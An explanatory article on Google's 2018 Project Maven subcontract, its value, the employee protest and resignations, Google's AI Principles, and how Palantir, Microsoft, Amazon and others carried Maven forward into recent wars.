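# Google's 2018 decision not to renew its Project Maven contract

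## What Google supplied to Project Maven and what the contract was worth

Project Maven is a US Department of Defense program that began in 2017 by applying machine learning to military drone video. Google joined as a subcontractor that September. After thousands of its employees petitioned against the work and about a dozen resigned, the company said in June 2018 that it would not renew the contract, and published AI Principles that ruled out weapons. It has since returned to military work, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the department use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", as Fortune (2026) reported.

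### Why the Pentagon started the project

Breaking Defense (2017) reported when Project Maven began that the Pentagon's drones were recording more video than the military's imagery analysts could keep up with. Jack Shanahan, the Air Force lieutenant general who directed Maven, argued that year that adding 1,000 analysts was not a realistic answer, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017).

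Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel at the Pentagon, proposed using AI instead to Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project, Work asked for a demonstration, and a colleague of Cukor's went to San Francisco and paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage. The model could put a white dot on the screen whenever one particular kind of object appeared. This convinced Work, and on 26 April 2017 he signed a memo founding the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, or Project Maven. Cukor ran the team day to day. It started with six members, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

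China's importance as a motive is harder to determine. In the Department of Defense memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), Work assigned the team to the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS), but he justified the effort by the need to keep ahead of "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors", without naming any. According to Kraus, China is the foremost adversary throughout Manson's book, which is based on hundreds of interviews. A University of Oxford (2026) notice for a talk by Manson describes Cukor as driven by the deaths of US troops and by the prospect of war with an AI-equipped China. These accounts come nine years later, from people who know how the rivalry developed, so they are weaker evidence than a document from 2017 would be. They are still consistent with the memo's wording, because the Islamic State was not a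 significant competitor in machine learning.

### From drone video to a flag on the screen

Project Maven's first task was object detection, in which software marks and labels things such as vehicles or people in an image or video frame. Cukor described the steps at a technology conference in summer 2017, and the Department of Defense's news service reported them in *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*.

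First, government analysts and engineers sorted and cleaned the footage, and a data-labeling company supplied services that let staff mark what the frames contained. Engineers then used the labeled frames to train a neural network, a program that adjusts its internal settings until its output matches the labels. This training required a large supply of graphics processors. The trained model ran on new video and flagged anything that resembled one of 38 classes of object, and a human analyst decided what each flag meant. Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work this way. He also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

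Work's memo called for new software in 90-day sprints, which is very fast for a military program, and he wanted something in the field by the end of the year. The team barely met that deadline. According to Kraus, special operators in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it. Later the models sometimes helped them spot people and vehicles, although more than half of the detections were still wrong.

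The Pentagon could not build such models alone. Cukor said "the only way to do that is with commercial partners alongside us." Shanahan was particularly interested in Google. At a 2017 conference, he joked that Google would not tell the Pentagon what it had, "unless anyone from Google wants to whisper in my ear later". The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018) later quoted the remark. Google and the Pentagon were already in contact. Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, led the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory body whose members advised on Maven. In August 2017, Defense Secretary James Mattis visited Google's headquarters to discuss AI and cloud computing. Google had its Maven contract the following month.

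### What Google said it supplied, and what its engineers did

Google described its role publicly only after the contract leaked in March 2018. Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, the first report on the contract, cited a spokesperson who said the company was providing TensorFlow APIs for object recognition on unclassified data. TensorFlow is Google's free, open-source software for building machine-learning models, and an API is a set of rules that lets one program use another. The spokesperson said the software picked out images for a person to check and was "for non-offensive uses only". Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, called the company's share a "tiny piece" and gave the example of scanning footage for landmines, according to Data Center Knowledge. In a blog post that June, Google referred to "low-res object identification" and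 said the overarching intent was to save lives.

Anyone can download TensorFlow for free. An internal work timeline obtained by The Intercept for *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) shows much of what the Pentagon was paying for. In October 2017, Shanahan visited Google's Advanced Solutions Lab and met 50 members of the team working on the project. The next week, on 27 October, a group from Google Cloud travelled to Beale Air Force Base, a major hub for drone pilots, to meet the Air Force data analysts who would use the software and be its "primary testers starting June 2018".

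The engineers' core task, according to the timeline, was "detection, classification, and (limited) tracking of certain classes of objects". Detection finds an object in the frame, classification assigns it to a type, and tracking follows it from frame to frame. Google staff were also working with the military on the user interface and considering harder uses that the customer had raised. This was product development for a particular client, well beyond providing a public software library.

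Gizmodo, which had published that first report, later obtained emails that suggest larger ambitions. According to Quartz's summary of the emails, Google pitched a "Google-earth-like" tool that would let users click on a building to see everything associated with it, and follow vehicles, people and crowds across a whole city in near-real time. The emails do not establish that Google finished such a system. Consistent with the pitch, *Easy as PAI (Publicly Available Information)* (2021), by Jack Poulson, who runs the research group Tech Inquiry, describes Google's subcontract as work on wide-area motion imagery, which is footage from cameras that film a very large area at once.

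The open-source claim was true but left out most of the work. The phrase "unclassified data" may well have been accurate. Gizmodo's report, which TOLOnews carried at length, explained that Google needed drone footage to train its models and lacked the government authorization to hold such sensitive material in its cloud, but sensitive material is not necessarily classified.

The dispute over "non-offensive" is about whether to judge the software by its own function or by how people use its output. Google's code marked objects and left every decision to a person, so the term fits if only the software's function counts. The Intercept reported that the team's technology was to help analysts "better target bombing strikes against the Islamic State". Work's memo supports considering that use as well, since he founded the project to give a military campaign "actionable intelligence". According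 to Kraus, Google's algorithms went on to support Maven's operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019.

### Four figures for one contract

Accounts of the deal give four sums, which measure different things. The smallest is $9 million. Greene told employees at a staff meeting after the news broke that the contract was "only" worth that much, according to a New York Times report that The Intercept cited.

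In a September 2017 email, Aileen Black, who led Google's sales to the US government, told colleagues about the Project Maven deal, which they had just won after a "5-month long race among AI heavyweights". She wrote, "Total deal $25-$30M, $15M to Google over the next 18 months." The remaining $10 million to $15 million was presumably for ECS Federal, the Virginia company that held the contract with the government, and any other suppliers.

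The contract's length is not in dispute. Greene told staff in June 2018 that it had always been "an 18-month contract", ending in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Nobody has publicly reconciled her figure of $9 million with Black's $15 million. Greene may have meant a rough annual value, since $15 million over 18 months averages $10 million a year, but this is a guess. If she meant the whole contract, she understated its value by two fifths.

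The largest figure, $250 million a year, is the most often repeated and the least certain. Black wrote, "As the program grows expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year." The Intercept took this to mean that Google expected its own revenue from military drone AI to rise from $15 million to $250 million a year, and in a follow-up The Intercept (2019) wrote that executives saw the potential for a $250 million annual contract. That reading has some support, since Black was a sales executive summing up a win and her sentence comes directly after the one about Google's share.

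"Spend is budgeted" may refer to the Pentagon's planned budget for all of Maven, to be divided among its several suppliers. This reading fits her words better, because "spend" is what a customer does and "the program" is most naturally Project Maven. Maven "includes companies other than Google", Simonite (2018) noted in *Pentagon Will Expand AI Project Prompting Protests at Google*, and the leaked emails mention that Amazon's cloud business had some Maven workloads. The scale of the funding also supports this reading. A month after the contract became public, the Pentagon allocated an additional $100 million to the entire project, well under half of what The Intercept's reading would give to Google alone every year. Engadget's *Google reportedly won't renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018) came closer to this reading, describing a "budget" that could grow to $250 million. The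 $250 million is best treated as a forecast for the program, of which Google hoped to win a good part. The best-supported figure for what Google stood to earn from its actual contract is $15 million.

Some outlets also name the wrong author. WinBuzzer (2018), for example, attributed the line about the total deal to Fei-Fei Li, the chief AI scientist at Google Cloud. Li was on the email chain, but the figures came from Black.

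### What Google hoped to gain besides the fee

The $15 million was very little for a company of Google's size, and the emails suggest that the sales team valued the contract mostly for what it might lead to. Amazon and Microsoft dominated the sale of cloud services to government, and they held security authorizations for sensitive data that Google lacked (BNN Bloomberg, 2018). Without those authorizations, Google could not compete for much of the Pentagon's business. Maven offered a way to catch up, because the Pentagon was "really fast tracking" Google's certification, according to Black, who called this "priceless".

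She seems to have been aiming for JEDI, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, a cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Black wrote that Maven was "directly related" to a memo of 13 September about moving the Pentagon to the cloud. That memo was not among the leaked emails, but the Pentagon had announced JEDI on 12 September, and The Intercept reasonably connected the two. Google later dropped out of the JEDI competition. A senior defense official called Maven a "pathfinder" that could lead to further work for Google, according to a Defense One article that Fortune (2018) summarized.

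### Why the deal stayed out of sight until March 2018

Google's contract was through a partner, ECS, rather than directly with the Pentagon, Black told her colleagues. The terms barred press releases unless both sides agreed, and she added that the Pentagon "will not say anything about Google without our approval."

Subcontracts of this kind are hard to trace. The government's main contract is with ECS Federal, and the Pentagon's policy was not to identify Maven contractors or subcontractors. When Poulson searched the public database of subcontracts in 2021, Google did not appear under ECS Federal's Maven contracts. Carahsoft, a reseller, was listed for work that included an object-detection algorithm. Google is one of the many companies whose products Carahsoft sells, but this does not prove that the algorithm was Google's.

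Black still worried about the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, and wrote of the need "to keep Google under the radar". The Intercept (2019) reported that when a reporter asked for documents on Google's role, the Pentagon found 5,000 pages and withheld them all as "critical infrastructure security information", a category that mostly covers things like explosives and pipelines. Steven Aftergood, a specialist in government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, doubted that every page had to be withheld. Partly because of the Pentagon's decision, much of the story still depends on leaked emails.

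People inside Google argued over whether to announce the deal before the news got out. Black expected it to get out eventually and asked whether it would be better to release it "on our terms". She thought the attention might do Google good. Li was more afraid of publicity. She had welcomed the contract, writing on 24 September that it "would be a great win", but she wanted any publicity to present it as ordinary cloud services and to "avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI", according to Quartz. In the emails that The Intercept published, she warned that AI in weapons was "red meat to the media" and said she did not know what would happen if reporters took up the idea that Google was secretly building it for the defense industry. She and Greene had spent the year promoting "Humanistic AI", and she wanted to protect that image. In these messages, Li objects only to how the work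 might look. When the emails became public, she said that she would not work on weaponized AI.

Google did not announce the contract. Employees who were not involved in the project first learned of it in late February 2018, when information about it appeared on an internal mailing list. The contract became public on 6 March, when Conger and Cameron reported on it and wrote that some of these employees were outraged.

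## How employee protest led Google to let the contract lapse

### Early objections in the cloud division

Some engineers were resisting military work before most of Google had heard of Maven. Early in 2018, a group in the cloud division refused to build a security feature called an "air gap", according to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018). An air gap physically separates one customer's computers from the rest of the network, which national security agencies particularly want. Without it, Google might have struggled to win parts of JEDI. One source told Bloomberg that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, heard the engineers' objections and said he would postpone the feature. Another said the group succeeded in reducing the feature's scope.

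The engineers' refusal to build the feature is fairly well supported. Bloomberg reported it, citing four current and former employees, although they spoke anonymously and Google declined to comment. They said that colleagues celebrated the engineers as the "Group of Nine" and that the boycott helped set off the larger protests. The practical effect may have been small, because the feature was not very difficult to build and Google could have given the job to someone else. *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019), a Fortune article based on interviews with 32 current and former employees, reports that several senior engineers were also raising concerns about Maven itself before most of the company knew of it. These may or may not have been the same engineers.

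The wider argument began in late February, when an employee wrote about Maven on Google's internal social network without permission and the news spread through the company's mailing lists. After Gizmodo made the contract public on 6 March, Greene defended the project at a staff meeting. Employees also raised Maven that month at TGIF, the weekly meeting where anyone at Google could question senior management. One woman said she had left a job at the Pentagon to avoid contributing to military technology, and asked how she could let management know that this was not okay. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, replied that being able to ask the question there was a powerful voice in itself. Kowitt's account suggests that few of the protesters found this enough.

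### What the letter asked for and how management replied

A group of employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and the New York Times published their letter on 4 April. Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* reprinted it in full. The letter opens, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." The employees demanded that Pichai cancel Maven immediately and that Google write, publish and enforce a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology."

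Greene had already assured staff that the technology would not "operate or fly drones" or "be used to launch weapons". The employees answered that this excluded only a narrow set of direct uses, and that the military could easily use the software to assist in those tasks once Google delivered it. They wrote, "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties." They also said that similar work by Microsoft and Amazon did not justify Google's, because Google had its own history, its "don't be evil" motto and a direct reach into billions of lives.

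Much of the letter is about Google's business interests. The employees warned that the contract would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent" when the public was already losing trust in the company. Pichai could accept this argument without sharing their view of drone warfare, and it is close to the reason Greene eventually gave for dropping the work.

Executives told worried employees that Maven was defensive, and a spokesperson said in April that the technology was "intended to save lives" and to spare people tedious work. Google also pointed out that its software was open source. Gizmodo (2018) noted that this complicated the demand to cancel, because the military could keep using the software even if Google withdrew. But the military would have lost the custom work of Google's engineers. Some managers appealed to support for "our" military, which did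 not always persuade a global workforce.

The company held three town halls on the ethics of AI, with speakers for and against Maven. Meanwhile, the organizers made sure someone asked about the project at TGIF every week. They handed out stickers, made mocking memes and kept a count of the people who quit.

Google also faced pressure from outside the company. In April the Tech Workers Coalition, a labor group, started a petition asking Google to abandon Maven and other companies, including IBM and Amazon, to refuse Pentagon work. By the start of June, more than 700 academics had signed a separate letter, The Intercept reported. They wanted Google to end the contract and promise not to make military use of the personal data it collects.

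### How many signed and how many resigned

Reports differ on how many employees signed the letter, mostly because people kept signing. The count was just over 3,000 when the letter became public in early April, nearly 4,000 in mid-May and more than 4,000 at the start of June. *Tech Workers Versus the Pentagon* (Tarnoff, 2018), which introduces an interview with one of the organizers, gives the highest figure, nearly 5,000. Kowitt gives the same number a year later as the eventual total. "More than 4,000" and "nearly 5,000" can both be true of June 2018, but the letter circulated inside the company, so outsiders could not easily count the names.

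A Google spokesman said in April that most people had signed before the company had a chance to explain the project, according to a New York Times extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. This may have been true of the first 3,000, but more than 1,000 others signed over the next two months, while Greene and her colleagues were explaining it. Bloomberg calculated that 4,000 signatures amounted to roughly 5% of Google's full-time staff. The company liked to stress that this was a small minority, but it was very large for a protest against a single contract.

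The resignations became public on 14 May, when Gizmodo reported that "about a dozen" employees were leaving over Maven. Its reporters had spoken to several of them, and multiple sources described to Gizmodo a shared internal document in which many had written their reasons for leaving. This is good sourcing for an approximate number, but it comes from one outlet, and later reports add little independent support. *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018), for example, credits the figure to Gizmodo.

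Two people who left have spoken under their own names. Tyler Breisacher, a software developer who joined Google in 2011, resigned in April and told Bloomberg that the company had not communicated clearly about the contract or how the military was using its software. Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland, called the project "such a betrayal" and told Kowitt that her own work would have enabled later stages of Maven.

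Some accounts put the number of resignations much higher. Kelleher (2018) wrote in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that "dozens" resigned in May, and Tarnoff also wrote "dozens". The organizers were keeping their own count, so Tarnoff's figure could include people Gizmodo did not know about, or it could equally be a loose version of "a dozen". Without the organizers' list, "about a dozen" by mid-May is the best-supported figure, though the final total may have been higher.

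Some of the employees who resigned objected to any military work, and others thought that people, not algorithms, should do this potentially lethal work. Many complained that executives had become less open and less willing to listen. A few cited unrelated matters, such as Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference. Gizmodo called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision.

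### What Greene announced on 1 June

By the end of May, Google was preparing to make some concessions. It told the New York Times that its forthcoming AI principles would rule out the use of AI in weaponry. A Google Cloud spokesperson repeated this to The Intercept (2018) on 31 May, the day the leaked emails about the contract's value came out. The next morning, Greene told staff at Weather Report, the cloud division's weekly meeting, that there would be "no follow-on to Maven".

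Google would therefore keep working on Maven until the 18-month term ended in March 2019, rather than cancel the contract as employees had asked. According to The Intercept's sources, Google did not promise to refuse other military contracts involving AI, and it was still pursuing JEDI. Some early reports had the wrong end date. The Associated Press (2018), summarizing other outlets, wrote that the deal would run to "the end of 2019", which does not fit an 18-month contract signed in September 2017.

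The public learned of Greene's explanation only through people who had been at the meeting or knew what she had said there. Three sources described it to Gizmodo. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) quotes Gizmodo's report at length. In Gizmodo's paraphrase, Greene said that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company, and that it had taken the work when it was "more aggressively pursuing military work". BuzzFeed News and the New York Times each had a source for the announcement too, though the outlets' sources may have overlapped.

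Google confirmed the decision on 7 June but did not confirm the reason. In a public blog post, Greene wrote that there had been calls to cancel the contract and that she wanted to be "unequivocal that Google Cloud honors its contracts". She said the company would not seek follow-on contracts for Maven and was working with its customer to fulfill its obligations in a way consistent with the new principles. She did not mention any harm from the backlash. She also wrote that Google had seen the need for such principles when it first considered the contract. Google did not produce them until about nine months after signing, and one of the employees who resigned had told Gizmodo that the ethical questions "should have been addressed before we entered this contract".

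The next day, Greene sent staff an internal note about what she called the "trust issue that has developed". She admitted she had been wrong to tell them the contract was worth $9 million, "when it actually was a different number". She said she had not corrected this sooner because the correction would have leaked and started another "press cycle".

Pichai later played down the protest's role. "We don't run the company by referendum," he said at a New York Times conference that year, explaining that he had listened to the people actually building AI. *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) reported that many of Google's top AI researchers feared the contract was a first step toward using the technology in advanced weapons. Pichai could therefore have been responding to internal opposition even if he gave these researchers' opinion more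 weight than the number of signatures.

The evidence that the protest caused the decision is strong. Greene could truthfully describe Maven as an 18-month contract, but her sales team had expected the program to grow and wanted Google's role to grow with it. No reporting suggests that the work had failed technically or that the Pentagon wanted Google to leave. The effects of the letter, the resignations, the researchers' unease and the bad press are harder to separate because each intensified the others.

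### What the AI Principles ruled out

Pichai published the AI Principles on 7 June in a post for Google. He called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". Seven are objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, testing for safety and being accountable to people. Under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue", he also listed four areas in which Google would not design or deploy AI.

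Google ruled out technologies that cause or are likely to cause "overall harm". Where there was a material risk of harm, it would go ahead only if it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks", and with suitable safety constraints. The rule therefore left Google to weigh the benefits against the risks itself.

Google said it would not build weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or "directly facilitate" their injury. Bloomberg's *Google Renounces AI Weapons; Will Still Work With Military* quoted a tweet by Miles Brundage, then an AI policy researcher at the University of Oxford, who pointed out that a focus on injury to people might still permit cyberattacks, or autonomous weapons aimed at buildings. His reading depends on the condition about injury applying to weapons as well as to "other technologies". If it applies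 only to "other technologies", Google had ruled out weapons of every kind. Pichai's plainer statement in the Google post that set out the rule, "we are not developing AI for use in weapons", supports the stricter reading.

Google pledged not to gather or use information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Peter Asaro, a professor at The New School who had organized an academics' letter against Maven, objected that the norms on espionage, mass surveillance and even drone surveillance are contested. The digital-rights group EFF (2018) worried that Google might treat whatever governments already do as the norm, when many of them spy on the citizens of almost every other country. EFF thought Google would do better to avoid AI-assisted surveillance systems altogether.

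The last exclusion covers technologies whose purpose "contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". EFF again thought Google was avoiding the harder questions, because it is not settled how many of those principles apply to AI, particularly in military use.

Pichai then gave examples of military and government work that Google would continue: cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Greene's post the same day added productivity tools and "other forms of cloud initiatives", a phrase broad enough to cover JEDI. The employees had asked for a ban on "warfare technology", which could include systems that help an army fight but do not directly injure anyone. Google instead banned weapons, and said in the post announcing the ban that it would "actively look for more ways" to help the military.

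### Would the principles have excluded Maven?

Google told Bloomberg that it would not have bid for Maven if its AI principles had already existed. It is much less clear that the wording of the principles would have prevented a bid.

The relevant test is whether the software's "principal purpose or implementation" was to cause injury or directly facilitate it. Sources told the Center for Public Integrity that Maven's object detection helped analysts narrow their focus on potential targets but did not select the targets or order strikes. On this description, the software's principal purpose was to sort video. Any injury would come only after an analyst had interpreted the result and a commander had acted on it, so it is difficult to show that the software directly facilitated injury.

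The best case for exclusion depends on the word "implementation", which could refer to how a customer uses the technology. Wakabayashi and Shane noted that some drones rely on this kind of analysis to identify people for missile strikes. If the military used Google's detections mainly for strikes, the software might fail the test. But the same detections could help analysts follow a convoy or watch over a base, and Google had no obvious way of knowing which use was the main one. A company that wanted the contract could have defended it under this wording.

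A Google representative told The Verge that the company would likely not have become involved in Project Maven if its AI principles had already existed. The Verge observed that the principles would hypothetically permit the project, since Google considered it "non-offensive", but the representative said that it was too close for comfort. Google was therefore excluding Maven by its own judgment and could judge a later project differently.

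The principles gave Google some basis for such a judgment. Under the seventh objective, the company promised to consider how easily a technology could be adapted to a harmful use, and whether it was supplying general-purpose tools or developing a custom solution. Maven was a custom product that the military could readily adapt to targeting, so it did badly on both. However, these were factors to weigh, and Google did not say how much each should count.

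### Who would enforce the rules

The principles had a fairly warm reception outside the company. EFF called them "a good first step" and recommended that other companies consider similar guidelines. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a ban on fully autonomous weapons, welcomed the pledge. Employees told Bloomberg that the internal response was lukewarm. One who had signed the letter was glad Google had finally addressed the issue but said the principles did not go far enough.

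The most serious criticism was that Google alone would interpret and enforce its AI principles. EFF wrote that without independent review, the public would have to rely on the company's "internal, secret processes". Human-rights scholars writing in The Conversation similarly objected that Google had promised "appropriate human direction and control" without explaining who would decide what was appropriate, or on what basis. The lack of outside review mattered more because many of the exclusions depended on judgment. An outsider could check whether Google was building a missile, but not whether it had honestly concluded that a project's benefits substantially outweighed its risks.

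Google responded by setting up an internal process. It planned to add the principles to its existing product reviews and create a review board that year, a person familiar with the company told Bloomberg. Six months later, Kent Walker, its senior vice president for global affairs, described a formal review structure for new projects, products and deals, and Google said it had completed more than 100 reviews, VentureBeat reported. This was a reasonable reply to anyone who doubted that Google would apply the principles at all, but it did not meet the demand for independent review. Google also formed an AI advisory council, but disbanded it in April 2019 after employees protested the inclusion of the head of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

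Google could also change its AI rules without anyone else's agreement. Pichai had written in 2018 that the company would show "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time", and Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance in February 2025.

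## Who took over the work after Google left

Palantir, a data-analysis company with CIA backing, is usually said to have taken over Google's contract. This is partly right about the display software that US forces now use, but mostly wrong about the object detection that Google had been working on. The Next Web (2019) repeated the claim in December 2019, relaying a Business Insider report.

ECS Federal kept the government contract as Maven's main support contractor after Google left, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Experts Needed to Lead ‘Project Maven’ Move Within DOD*. Cukor had wanted Google for two jobs, Manson explained in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026). Google was to produce the algorithms that find objects in drone video, and Cukor also hoped it would build a kind of Google Earth for war, a digital map showing the detections alongside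 other intelligence. Different companies ended up with the algorithms and the map.

### What happened to Google's algorithms

Google's algorithms remained in Maven after the company left. According to Kraus, the military was using Maven at more than 60 sites in 2018, including at least eight in Afghanistan, where it used Google's algorithms.

In early 2019, Kent Walker wrote in an email that The Intercept obtained that an unnamed technology company would take over the work and use "off-the-shelf Google Cloud Platform" for some of it. He specified that this meant basic computing power, not Google's AI services, and added that Google's internal ethics review had approved the new vendor. Walker did not explain which parts of Maven would run on Google's machines or how much Google would earn from them, and a spokesman would only repeat the email.

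Under the arrangement, Google would no longer develop AI for Maven but would still rent computers to the company that did. This was consistent with the wording of Greene's promise, but employees had asked for much more.

Kraus writes that another company maintained the algorithms until Apple bought it in early 2020 and stopped the work. He does not name the company, but Manson told The Wire China that a small startup called Xnor.ai had kept Google's algorithms going. The Information also reported at the time, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Apple had ended Xnor.ai's Maven work after acquiring it. Apple paid around $200 million for the company, according to GeekWire, probably because its software could recognize objects on very small, low-power devices such as phones.

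Xnor.ai was very likely also the vendor in Walker's email. Nobody has confirmed this publicly, but he was describing a handover of the same work at the same time. If it was the vendor, Google approved the company that kept its algorithms in military use, and Apple ended the arrangement about a year later.

### Microsoft, Amazon and the other suppliers

Microsoft and Amazon now do most of the work that people usually think Palantir took over. Poulson found their subcontracts in federal records, and Forbes first reported them. Microsoft received about $30 million for work that began in 2019, and Amazon's cloud business received about $20 million for work from 2020, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Amazon and Microsoft picked up $50m in US military drone surveillance contracts*. The total of roughly $50 million is more than three times the $15 million Google's sales team had expected.

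The link to Maven is partly an inference. Silicon UK's *Microsoft, Amazon Win Project Maven Contracts* explained that the two companies' subcontracts do not mention the project, but other subcontracts under the same ECS Federal contracts do. Poulson also noted that the Pentagon was asking for technology similar to what Google was going to create. Manson's later *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* supports him, reporting that Amazon and Microsoft now deliver Maven's algorithms. However, Cukor had enlisted Microsoft and other companies early on, and Amazon already had some Maven workloads while Google was on the project, so neither simply replaced Google.

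Many smaller suppliers were also involved. *Data Fusion, "Publicly Available Information", and Project Maven* (Poulson, 2022) lists more than 20 subcontractors on a single ECS Federal contract, codenamed Kubera. Palantir was one of them, so for part of its Maven work it was a subcontractor to ECS, as Google had been. Clarifai, an AI startup that reportedly worked on Maven with Xnor.ai, provided facial recognition. The contract also covered captured enemy materials and the collection of publicly available information about people and their networks, which is much broader than the "low-res object identification" Google had described in 2018.

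Some accounts name Anduril as another successor to Google. Anduril, a defense startup, joined Maven in 2018 to combine data from different sensors. *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* (Poulson, 2023) called it "questionable" to say that Palantir and Anduril had taken over, because public records do not show what Amazon and Microsoft did afterward.

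Those records are also incomplete. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) lists five awards between September 2018 and February 2020: three contracts for ECS Federal, one for a company called MORSE, and a research agreement with Carnegie Mellon University. Poulson reports in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that the Pentagon later deleted the public record of one of the ECS contracts, worth $142 million, citing national security exceptions in the procurement rules. The $50 million for Microsoft and Amazon is therefore best read as a minimum.

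### How Palantir came to build the platform

At first, Maven had no display of its own. Analysts saw its detections inside whatever software they already used to watch drone footage. Cukor wanted a single screen for everything, and he wanted Google's best people to build it. He told Manson that he had tried DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and got no response. He then tried Google Brain, the company's main AI research group in the US, also without success. He ended up with Google Cloud, which was looking for customers.

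When Google decided in 2018 not to renew its contract, Cukor telephoned Aki Jain, one of Palantir's early engineers, and flew out to make his pitch. He already knew the company's software because he had helped introduce it in Afghanistan in 2011, where it gained 250 users within eight weeks, according to Kraus. Palantir was reluctant because it wanted to analyze data, not just build a screen to display it. It eventually agreed and spent six months developing a pilot in competition with other organizations. Its version became the Maven Smart System.

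Palantir began this work while Google's contract was still running, on a product that Google is not known to have finished. The popular account is right that Google's decision led Cukor to Palantir. The two jobs are easy to confuse because a platform that displays detections looks, from the outside, much like the software that makes them. An anonymous source told Business Insider in 2019 that Palantir was building AI to analyze drone video, but Manson's heavily sourced account is better evidence.

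People disagree about whether the competition was fair. Some people involved told Manson that Cukor had favored Palantir, and she found that he spent hours at its offices on Friday nights. She thinks he always expected the company to win. Cukor strongly denies favoring Palantir, and Manson told Hendrix that, as far as she understands, no complaint against him was upheld.

Maven mattered a great deal to Palantir, which several of Manson's sources said had been on its way out of the Pentagon, although she notes that this is contested. Maven paid little at first, but Poulson found that by September 2020 Palantir had a Maven contract that would be worth $91.2 million over about two years. In May 2023 the Pentagon published its reasons for buying another $13 million of the software without competition, arguing that rival systems would need dozens and perhaps hundreds of additional connections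 to data sources.

### From a pilot to a standard system

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the Maven Smart System for targeting in 2020 and first used it on a large scale in operations after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. American staff used the system to find Russian equipment and passed the locations to Ukraine as "points of interest", a name chosen to avoid the word "target". They sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest, according to Kraus.

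In this war, the detection software failed to recognize tanks or objects in snow, and its scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent, Manson told The Wire China. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson 2026), she recounted that the team collected new satellite images and called Microsoft and Amazon for better algorithms. The scores then began to recover.

In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract for the Maven Smart System worth up to $480 million. A year later it raised the limit by $795 million, to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025). The limit is the most the military may order and doesn't show how much Palantir has received. At the time of the increase, an Army official said that "no acquisition decisions have been made".

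In May 2025, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth said that Maven had more than 20,000 active users, more than double the number in January. At the time, he led the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the Pentagon agency that analyzes satellite and aerial imagery. His count covered more than 35 software tools, so it may have included people who didn't use Palantir's platform. NATO acquired its own version that spring, and by October ten member states were seeking it for their own forces, Manson writes. In September 2025, the U.S. Marine Corps announced a license that gave every Marine access to Maven.

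The largest use so far has been in the 2026 war with Iran. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said it hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 12,000 by early April. It credited AI with reducing some tasks from hours or days to seconds, but did not name the software. Manson told Hendrix that she had identified it in her reporting as the Maven Smart System, working with computer vision and Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. She cautioned that the pace of the strikes was not necessarily due to AI.

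An NGA official told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the US could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000. This is one official's rough estimate of capacity, and it does not measure how often the targets were correct.

In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote in a memo that the Maven Smart System would become a program of record, which he said would give it stable funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). A program of record is part of the military's formal budgeting and acquisition system, as *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026) explains, so it does not depend on temporary arrangements. Manson reported that the change was due by September.

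Other accounts date this status to November 2023 because they refer to the NGA's program, which includes the computer-vision work on drone and satellite imagery. Feinberg's memo covers Palantir's platform. The Pentagon began splitting most of Maven between the NGA and its own Chief Digital and AI Office in 2022, DefenseScoop reported. The detection software and the display therefore became permanent programs more than two years apart.

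### How the Pentagon reacted to losing Google

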